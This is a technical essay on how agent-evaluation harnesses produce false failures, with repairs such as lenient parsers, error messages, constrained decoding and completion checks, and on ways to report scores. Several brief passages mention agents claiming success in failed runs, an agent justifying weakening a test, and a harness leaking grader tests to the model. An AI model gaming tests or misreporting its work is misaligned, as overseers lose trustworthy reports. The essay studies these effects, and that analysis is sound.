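A model can recover from a failed tool call and still fail the task. Qwen3.8 27B scored 25.9 in the harness Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode. It tended to call `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a similarly named tool, but Goose doesn't, and models there are meant to read text files through the shell. On a task about recovering a calibration certificate, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen the image reader and an incomplete filename, then repeated both mistakes in its next calls. It eventually read the file but never wrote the plan the task required, and it scored zero, compared with 0.92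 in OpenCode.

Luna labeled 40 of Qwen's 41 sampled tool errors in Goose as recovered, so the labels could understate the harm from these errors. But tool errors don't explain the whole gap. On two other tasks where Qwen scored zero in Goose, it worked out the main decisions and then kept reconsidering details without writing anything down.

### Why a sample chosen by score doesn't give a rate

The 11.8% applies to the sample, not to all the runs in *Harness-Bench*. For each pairing, *Harness-Bench* sampled separately from each score band to get enough runs to study, which left small bands heavily overrepresented. Qwen in Goose is an extreme case, and its published results are enough to work out the numbers.

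| Score | All runs | Sampled runs | Runs represented by each sampled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 49 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 to just under 1 | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Below 0.80 | 212 | 47 | 4.5 |

Half of the 80 sampled runs contained a tool error. The estimated tool-error rate across all 274 of Qwen's runs in Goose would be about 66% if all 40 of those runs came from the lowest band, and about 34% if as many as possible came from the two higher bands. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 50%, even before allowing for chance.

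The researchers kept each run's probability of selection, which would let them weight the counts to estimate a rate for the whole benchmark. The published counts are unweighted, and *Harness-Bench* says they are not estimates of how common the errors are overall. The lack of weighting has less effect on the comparison between full-credit runs and the rest, because every pairing contributes 20 full-credit runs and 60 others. Weighting could still change that comparison if the errors cluster in one of the lower bands.

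### Failures with format as the main cause

Sun and colleagues assigned each failed run a single cause. OpenAI's Codex read the logs and summarized what went wrong, and GPT-4o then classified the failure using only that summary. Wrong strategy was the most common cause at 30%, followed by gaps in domain knowledge at 25% and abandoned or incomplete work at 17%. Output format errors accounted for 10%.

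Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the 152 public tasks. If every other run counted as a failure, about 132 runs failed, and the 10% share is roughly a dozen of them. Relabeling one or two runs would change that share by about a percentage point.

In many of these runs, the format error probably decided the grade. Most tasks in Agents' Last Exam have a gate, such as a check that the file opens without an error, and a run that fails the gate scores zero whatever else it got right. But passing the gate is often easier than the rest of the task. In one run on a radiology task, the agent had to choose between two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays and submit three tables with fixed columns. It submitted all three tables with all nine cases but scored 0.33 because many of its choices were wrong.

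A rough calculation shows that the share of failures attributed to format could be much larger than the share that are false failures. Suppose 13 runs failed on format. Of the other 139 runs, 20 passed, or 14%. If the same proportion of the 13 had correct content, about two would have passed with a better format, which is 1.5% of all failures. The true figure could well be higher, since GPT-4o was meant to use the format category only when the agent's approach was sound. If all 13 had correct content, the figure would be 10%.

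Some of the 10% may not involve protocol rules. A professional deliverable often has to be in a particular format so the next person can use it, and that requirement comes from the task, not the harness. The category combines failures to meet such requirements with files saved in the wrong folder.

The categories also overlap. GPT-4o was instructed to choose the "domain knowledge gap" category whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake. An expert would usually know which file format a client expects, so GPT-4o may have put some format errors in that category.

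### Turing's count of delivery failures

Park analysed the 45 hardest tasks in Turing's own Terminal-Bench 3.0 set. Ten pairings of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 3,600 runs. Of the 2,980 failed runs, only 54 (1.8%) failed at delivery. In the other 98.2%, the agent delivered a usable result with the wrong content. Misreading the problem was the largest category, at 38.4%.

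Turing removed failures caused by the harness or the grader before it calculated these shares. A correct answer that a faulty parser rejected would be missing from both the 54 and the 2,980. Park doesn't say how many failures Turing removed, so the 1.8% can't be treated as an upper limit on false failures.

The labelling could also lower the share of protocol failures. Reviewers had identified a trap in each task in advance, and Turing compared the grader's verdict with that trap. A run in which the agent fell into the trap and also broke a format rule would probably count as a reasoning failure. The effect would be small if agents rarely broke format rules, but the published figures don't show how often they did.

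Many of the 54 delivery failures may be runs that broke off before the work was done, rather than good work saved in the wrong place. An agent that saves a finished file under the wrong name will normally test it and report success. Agents claimed success after a passing check in 60% to 77% of the failures in every other category, but in none of these 54.

Turing sells hard reasoning tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they reveal more than simple ones. The count comes from a large set of runs, and Turing's interest is no reason to reject it, but the tasks were designed to produce the kind of failure that was most common in the results.

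### Format failures without a category of their own

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* defines the category closest to a protocol failure, "Wrong Output Schema". It applies when the agent's content is at least partly correct but the grader rejects its shape, encoding or key names. For example, the agent may return a number where the grader requires a string, or add extra prose around the answer.

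The study gives no share for this category. The Gemini judge missed too many of the cases that people had found, especially those with mismatched key names, so the researchers merged the category with five other unreliable ones under "Others". Among the categories reported separately, wrong factual answers, bugs and failed hidden tests were the most common for all three models. This was true in both the native harnesses and Terminus-2, which suggests that an unfamiliar harness wasn't the main reason the models failed.

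The judge also had no category for two relevant problems, "Wrong Output Location" and mismatches between the instructions and the grader. The human annotators had considered both, but the researchers left them out of the judge's prompt because one panel never used the first and the panels disagreed too often about the second.

In a separate human review, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Some graders had requirements that the tasks didn't state. One accepted "0.304" but not "30.4 percentage points", although the task didn't specify a unit. On a task from the automation project Ansible, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a dictionary format that the description never mentioned. Agents that fail only for such a reason are false failures, but a judge who checks their logs for broken instructions would miss them because the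 agents didn't break any.

The labelled runs come from tasks that strong models tend to fail, so the results also can't show how often models lose credit for format errors on easier tasks. A format error changes the grade only when the model would otherwise have solved the task.

### Why the shares differ

Counting timeouts as failures can considerably lower the share of failures that are protocol failures. Sun and colleagues left timeouts out, which made little difference because only 4.5% of Claude Code's runs reached the time limit. In the final test of *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, with nine models on 82 tasks, 453 of 1,259 failures (36%) were timeouts with no answer. If 6% of those 1,259 failures were format errors, excluding timeouts would raise that share to 9.4%.

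Task type matters because graders check different things. CORE-Bench checks named fields in a JSON file, so agents have many keys and types to get wrong. SciCode runs code, and the same labelling model found far fewer violations there. But an exact output format doesn't always make full credit rarer. In *Harness-Bench*, the 87 tasks tagged "output contract" averaged a full-credit rate of 26.1%, against 26.2% for all 274 general tasks. Their average partial score was lower (57 against 65), but they also differ from the other tasks in ways besides output format.

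The choice of harness affects how often tool errors occur. Goose had tool errors in 171 of its 800 sampled runs and OpenCode in 73. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra each had none in 80 sampled runs with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but had them in 6% to 24% of runs with other harnesses. This fits the evidence that models handle familiar tools better, although 40% of the Codex runs had too little evidence for a label.

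Fewer errors didn't lead to better grades. In Codex, Terra received full credit on 18.6% of tasks, its lowest rate among the seven harnesses, and Luna on 21.5%, its second lowest. A harness can have few tool errors and still do worse for other reasons, such as how it manages a long conversation.

Newer models probably make fewer format errors that lose them credit, but these studies aren't comparable enough to confirm it. The 62.8% figure comes from 2025 models and the 1.8% figure from 2026 models, but the studies also used different tasks, harnesses and definitions. *Harness-Bench*, which applies the same labelling rules to every model, found tool errors in 7.7% of Kimi K3's sampled runs and 17.5% of Gemma 4 31B's, a much smaller range than the one between studies.

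The number of labels allowed per run explains some of the remaining spread. Park allows only one cause per failure, as do Sun and colleagues, while a study that allows several labels counts a format error even if it had no effect.

### The figures closest to a false-failure rate

Several other figures are even less comparable to a false-failure rate. METR's 51% for GPT-4o consists mostly of mistakes in reasoning and planning, Faros's 6% counts missed rubric items, and failed-patch rates count rejected edits that the agent may have fixed later.

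The closest estimates come from experiments that changed a rule and checked how the grades changed. On CORE-Bench, correcting the grades turned about seven of Claude Opus 4.5's ten failures in Claude Code into passes. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, a more tolerant grader passed 15 of the 157 tables that had failed, or 9.6%. On Cho's HEAT-24, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed ten tasks with the balanced prompt and passed at least nine of them with the light prompt.

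Even these rates don't measure protocol rules alone, because some of the corrections dealt with vague tasks or errors in the stored data. The samples for CORE-Bench and HEAT-24 are also tiny. More importantly, the researchers had reason to suspect a fault in these benchmarks or prompts before they measured it. The rates show how bad the problem can get in a particular setup, and they probably overstate how common it is in agent benchmarks generally.

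## How to repair a harness, and which harness to report

An evaluator who finds a false failure can reword the prompt, loosen the parser, improve the error message, restrict what the model can generate, move the formatting to a separate step, or check the work before accepting it. Some of these repairs only stop the harness from losing finished work, but others help the model with the task itself, which changes what the score measures.

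### Rewording the boilerplate

Editing the prompt is the easiest repair. In the time-zone example, the ban on changing tests and configuration files could become "Change tests and configuration files only where the task requires it." A model that obeyed the old ban could then add the missing line to `setup.cfg`. The new wording also makes it easier for an agent to justify weakening a test, but this does little harm in SWE-bench because the grader runs its own tests.

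Adding an instruction to the prompt can cause a new problem. When Paturi and colleagues told models that tools were optional, GPT-OSS 20B began to skip tools it needed.

Prompts are also a weak way to change a model's habits. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness for small models that run on a laptop. They tested a prompt that told a 2-billion-parameter model to reread the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. They used it on 18 tasks in Mingbird and three other harnesses. Changes in average score ranged from −0.047 to +0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mingbird's lead over the others didn't change detectably. With one run per task, the test could have missed a small effect.

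A prompt that prevents errors may not raise the score. Mingbird's prompt tells the model that it is running on Windows and lists Windows commands. On two test tasks, this text reduced invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run. The average score was 0.41 with the text and 0.50 without it, a difference well within the noise. The model usually recovered after its first failed command anyway.

### Accepting calls that are nearly right

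A parser can treat `old_str` as `old_string`, ignore a field it doesn't recognise, or remove a stray comma. This takes a few lines of code and no extra replies from the model. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same slightly malformed call can fail in a strict harness and succeed in a permissive one.

Accepting an alias is safe if it has only one possible meaning. Ignoring a field, as mini-SWE-agent does with the `timeout` argument, is riskier. If an edit tool ignored `replace_all`, it might change only the first of two matching lines while the model proceeded as if both had changed.

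Some harnesses go further and guess the intended action when a model's output is malformed. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which two models cooperate in a bomb-disposal game, tries partial matching and fuzzy JSON recovery before it reports an error. If the recovery works, the model isn't told that its output was malformed. The harness could also carry out an action the model didn't choose, and the model would get credit if that action happened to be right.

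Automatic repair doesn't necessarily help agents complete more tasks. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) tested agents on tools whose schemas had changed. An agent with schema repair recovered in 49.7% of these cases, while a simpler agent never did. But their success rates were almost the same, 49.7% with repair and 50.3% without, and the repairing agent broke more policy rules. *ToolMisuseBench* suggests the repairing agent was over-correcting.

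*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) limits this risk by rechecking required fields, types and permitted values after every repair, and by capping the number of repairs in each run. A repaired call can pass these checks and still differ from what the model intended. If simple fixes fail, a language model rewrites the call, so a benchmark that used this method would partly measure the repair step.

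Counting the errors first can show whether these repairs are worth building. Only three of Mingbird's 72 main runs contained an argument or parsing error, and a test task designed to trigger its argument repair never did. The count may be too low, since a second reader who checked 24 runs from the wider experiment found format problems in four of them that the counting script had missed.

### A specific error message and another try

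Rejecting the call and explaining why avoids guessing. "`old_string` must not be empty" is more useful than "invalid tool call" because it identifies what to change. The message's placement can matter as much as its content.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, scored models' next action in 60 invented scenarios where a tool call had just failed. Depending on the error, the model should repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, five of six models corrected a fixable call in 2% to 80% of cases. When a note in the user's message described the failure instead, the same five almost always repeated or corrected the call as they should.

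This version of the note did best on average, but it removed the failed call from the conversation, which made Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the original message and after 2% with this version of the note. It stopped after all of them when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed in a new user message.

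Woo and colleagues then tested the corrected version on whole tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately injected tool failures, the correction raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on 24 longer tasks from another benchmark. Some ToolMaze passes are runs in which the model correctly gave up on a permanent fault instead of completing the task.

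The software had to infer the type of failure from the error text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program given the exact fault scored 16.8 to 18.5 points higher. Most of these failures came from the tools rather than from malformed calls, so the gains may not carry over to format errors. But a harness rejects malformed calls with its own parser, so it can always give the exact reason.

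Retrying malformed calls uses up steps an agent needs for the task. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gave a model with half a billion parameters as few as three steps per task, so a single malformed call could use up a third of them. Formal schemas reduced malformed calls compared with a prose description of the same tools, but the model was too weak to solve any task under any condition, so the results don't show whether better error messages can help an agent recover and finish a task. A benchmark could leave rejected calls out of the step count and cap them separately.

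A retry can also do damage if the first attempt worked but its confirmation was lost, since the model might then send a payment twice. Woo and colleagues recommend telling the model to retry only when a call just reads data or is safe to repeat. In *GPTNT*, where the game moves on between turns, even a mild request to check the output made models repeat an action that was now out of date.

### Strict tool calling, one token at a time

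Strict tool calling prevents malformed calls instead of repairing them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero, then rescales the rest to add up to 1. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then

new probability of t = p(t) / Z if the schema permits t, and 0 otherwise.

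Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers, where a model might send `"2"` or `"two"` instead of `2`. Suppose `passengers` is the only field, the right value is 2, and the model has already opened the arguments with `{`. The probabilities below are invented, and a real tokenizer may split the text differently.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
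|---|---|---|
| `{` | `"passengers":` 0.90, `"seats":` 0.10 | `"passengers":` 1.00 |
| `{"passengers":` | `2` 0.60, `"` 0.30, `3` 0.10 | `2` 0.86, `3` 0.14 |
| `{"passengers":2` | `}` 0.70, `,` 0.20, `0` 0.10 | `}` 0.875, `0` 0.125 |

Without masking, the model writes the correct call with probability 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 38%. Masking raises this to 75%. The other 25% of the time, the model writes a valid but wrong call, such as a booking for 3 or 20 passengers.

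Anthropic's *structured outputs* lists invalid JSON, missing fields and wrong types among the errors that masking removes, and advertises "No retries". That promise holds only for schema errors. An edit can satisfy the schema and still fail because its old text doesn't occur in the file. Strict calling ended the invented fields that Ronacher found in Claude's edits because an extra field is a schema error.

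A new schema probably adds a short delay, but Anthropic caches compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use. A bigger problem for benchmarks is that developers support different schema rules. Anthropic's examples forbid extra fields with the keyword `additionalProperties`, which Gemini doesn't accept, according to Zhu, Sun and colleagues. An evaluator may therefore be unable to give every model the same strict schema.

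### Whether constrained output makes answers worse

Asking for a format could distract a model from the problem, and masking could push it towards text it wouldn't normally write. Three recent sources disagree about which matters more. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic questions in four formats. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three models in JSON. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and format the same and changed only the masking. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last row covers six Qwen models that had to join the last letters of four names.

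| Source | Effect of asking for the format | Added effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | −4.2 on average | −1.6 on average |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | −5.7 to +3.4 | −1.2 for Qwen3-8B, −4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, −25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not isolated | +1.1 to +2.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the model's reasoning is the same with and without masking. Masking divides the answer's probability by Z, which is never more than 1. In the experiment in the table, masking didn't affect the reasoning because each model finished it in ordinary text before the masking began. The guarantee no longer applies if the mask also covers the reasoning.

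Their gains also come partly from a hint in the schema, which required exactly four letters and so ruled out some wrong answers. A rule like this gives the model information about the solution as well as the format.

The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on the maths questions in ordinary text and lost only 2.7 points when Lee and colleagues asked for XML. With XML masking, its score fell to 29.5%, often because it wrote that it would solve the problem instead of giving an answer. JSON masking didn't lower its score. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained it for structured output mainly in JSON.

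Other problems can look like masking. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B first scored an implausible 27.2% because its thinking had been cut short.

Masking could still raise overall scores on a strict benchmark, which rejects every invalid output. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the format was invalid, so their results measure only the effect on reasoning. With masking, 92.2% of outputs were valid, compared with 55.7% without it. A strict benchmark would therefore reject many correct answers without masking.

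None of these experiments tested tool calls in an agent run, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that structured output does harm mainly when the model has to reason inside the structure, and that it is neutral for strong models. Agents usually reason before they write a call, so strict tool calling probably does little harm to strong models. The risk is greater for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that these models may give a wrong answer in a valid schema.

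### Solving first and formatting second

The harness can also let the model answer in ordinary text and then prompt it for the same answer in JSON. This should help models that wrap their JSON in prose, as Gemini did in Cho's experiment.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and significantly reduced it in two. On average, accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher than when the model answered directly in the format. Letting the model think before giving a single formatted answer raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points, but significantly reduced it in 11 combinations.

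The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that added fewer than 15 tokens per answer in their tests. The model reasons freely, and masking begins only when it reaches the final answer.

In a benchmark, the same model should do both the reasoning and the formatting. In the two-step experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model formatted the reasoning of models as small as 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger formatter could correct a small mistake, and the weaker model would get credit for the correction. Saving the first answer lets evaluators check whether formatting changed it.

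### Refusing to finish while a file is missing

The last repair is to check the work when the model signals that it is done. In the time-zone example, the harness could check that the patch includes `aliases.py` and, if it doesn't, refuse the submission and name the missing file. Mingbird does this, and it also runs any tests in the working folder, compares the model's summary with the files, and looks for unfinished items in the model's plan.

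Wang and Huang ran 18 tasks with four models in each of four harnesses, for 288 runs. In Mingbird, one of the harnesses, 40 of the 72 runs had at least one refused attempt to finish. Of these 40, 20 produced every required file and 36 ended with at least half credit. The other four were the only Mingbird runs that ended below half credit.

We don't know how the 36 runs would have ended without a refusal, so we can't say the refusals rescued them. Some may already have earned half credit when the model first tried to stop. Wang and Huang say the counts show only how often refusals happened and don't measure their effect.

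The comparison between harnesses can't settle this either, because the harnesses also had different prompts, tools and retry rules. Mingbird averaged 0.886 and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405, which is good evidence that Mingbird as a whole did better on these tasks. But Wang and Huang built both Mingbird and the tasks, and ran each combination only once. On 164 tasks from τ²-bench, which they didn't write, Mingbird scored 75.6% and the benchmark's own agent scored 69.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

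A separate experiment is better evidence for the checks. Wang and Huang took 18 tasks they hadn't used in development and ran a 2-billion-parameter model three times on each, with and without five of the six checks. The average score was 0.861 with all six and 0.710 with only one, a difference of 0.152 after rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. So the checks as a group help this small model. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the missing-file check alone, or whether larger models would improve as much.

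Each refusal adds at least one turn. More seriously, the check can reveal the grader's answer. On two of the main tasks, Mingbird ran the same test file as the scorer, so the model could see what it would be graded on. Turning off the test check in a later version lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score on one of these tasks from 1.0 to 0.571. Leaving out both tasks barely changed the overall averages.

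A benchmark can fairly check that a required file exists and opens, because the task already asks for that. If the harness also tells the agent which tests fail, it is helping with the solution, and a run that passes after that help was not a false failure before it.

### Three ways to report scores

A repair can favour the model its developers had in mind. In a coding test by Woo and colleagues, on tasks with a temporary fault, better error messages raised Qwen3-32B from three passes in six to all six, while Qwen3-8B fell from three to two. The samples are tiny, but a developer who tested only the larger model would have kept the change and widened the gap between the two. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether every model should get the same harness.

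In the earlier example, Model A did badly only with patches, while Model B did equally well with both edit formats. The three main reporting policies would give different impressions of the same runs.

| Policy | Published scores | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared harness, with patches | A 20, B 60 | Which model does better with this tool? |
| Best harness for each model | A 60, B 60 | What can each model do with a suitable tool? |
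| Every model-harness pair | A 20 and 60, B 60 and 60 | Which combination should I use? |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that models should be compared in a shared harness. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air the same so that only the shape of the wing varies. Developers could still improve their own products. The leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent follows this policy.

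But a shared harness can still favor some models, because it isn't equally familiar to all of them. Changing the harness can change the ranking, as when GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo swapped places in *UniACE*.

Reporting each model's score with its best harness makes more sense when evaluators want to know what a model could do, as they often do in safety testing. But this favors developers with the time and money to try more harnesses. Picking the highest score also rewards luck. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks in each of three equally good harnesses, its best score will average about 56% rather than 50%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

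Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), argue for reporting model-harness pairs because a model's name alone doesn't determine cost, speed or how much supervision a developer has to provide. This policy is the most useful one for someone choosing a product, but it needs many more runs and gives no single answer to which model is better.

### When the choice makes little difference

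Two comparisons suggest that the reporting policy often matters less than this debate implies. In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of two models, each in two harnesses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's own simple ReAct harness, and it ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness.

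METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, so there was no sign of an advantage in either direction. Codex came out ahead in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR concluded that the native harnesses made no large difference. These results don't prove the harnesses are equal, and METR published no interval for the size of the gap.

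METR had also repaired some false failures first. It looked for tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses, found correct answers that had been rejected for containing newlines or spaces, and rescored them. The result therefore applies to harnesses that someone has already checked for such faults. Early measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR may already have been using the better of its own harnesses for each model.

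Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so two harnesses with almost the same score could differ greatly in cost.

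Some gaps between harnesses are large. In Wang and Huang's main test, their 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the next best harness, while their 35-billion-parameter model averaged 0.941 and 0.896. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason their gaps differ.

Starace found gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA. The 28-point gap was for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, after he excluded runs hit by a provider's software fault. It was the largest gap among the Claude models on those questions, although Opus 4.7 was the strongest of them and Starace had expected the strongest models to depend least on the harness. When he counted the faulty runs as wrong, the gap was 14 points. On the easier questions, excluding those runs reduced the model's gap from 13 points to 3.

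For a public comparison of models, a shared harness is the best default, provided every model can use it. Before the full test, each model should make a tool call, edit a file and submit the result on a trivial task. Wang and Huang skipped this step, and 21 of the 72 runs in one of their comparison harnesses had no tool calls. Evaluators can then run a sample of tasks in each model's native harness. If the scores differ by more than the noise, they should publish both and look for the cause. They shouldn't choose a harness just because it has the fewest tool errors, since fewer errors didn't mean better grades in *Harness-Bench*.

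### What a report should publish

Most of the information a reader needs to spot false failures is already in the logs.

| What to publish | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, tool schemas, parser and grader code | Contradictory instructions, and rules that the task never states |
| Exact harness version | Changes between releases. On nine tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.914 in one Mingbird release and 0.788 in a later one |
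| Rejected and automatically repaired calls, by model, for passing and failing runs | Whether format errors are more common in runs that fail |
| Number of runs that submitted, crashed, timed out or left nothing to grade | Work that may never have reached the grader |
| Treatment of technical errors, and the retry limit for each harness | Gaps created by exclusions or extra attempts. Wang and Huang's harnesses allowed between 0 and 20 retries |
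| Repairs made for particular models | Help that other models didn't get |
| Runs per task, uncertainty and tokens used | Gaps that could be chance, and scores bought with much more computing |
| Transcripts and final files | Correct work that a different grader would accept |

The final files matter most, because they let other people regrade the work without paying for new runs. When they aren't available, the counts can still put an upper limit on how much a suspected fault could have changed the score. Wang and Huang recalculated the average for the harness that made no tool call in 21 runs, giving all 21 full marks. It rose from 0.479 to 0.762, still below Mingbird's 0.886, so those runs alone can't explain the whole gap.
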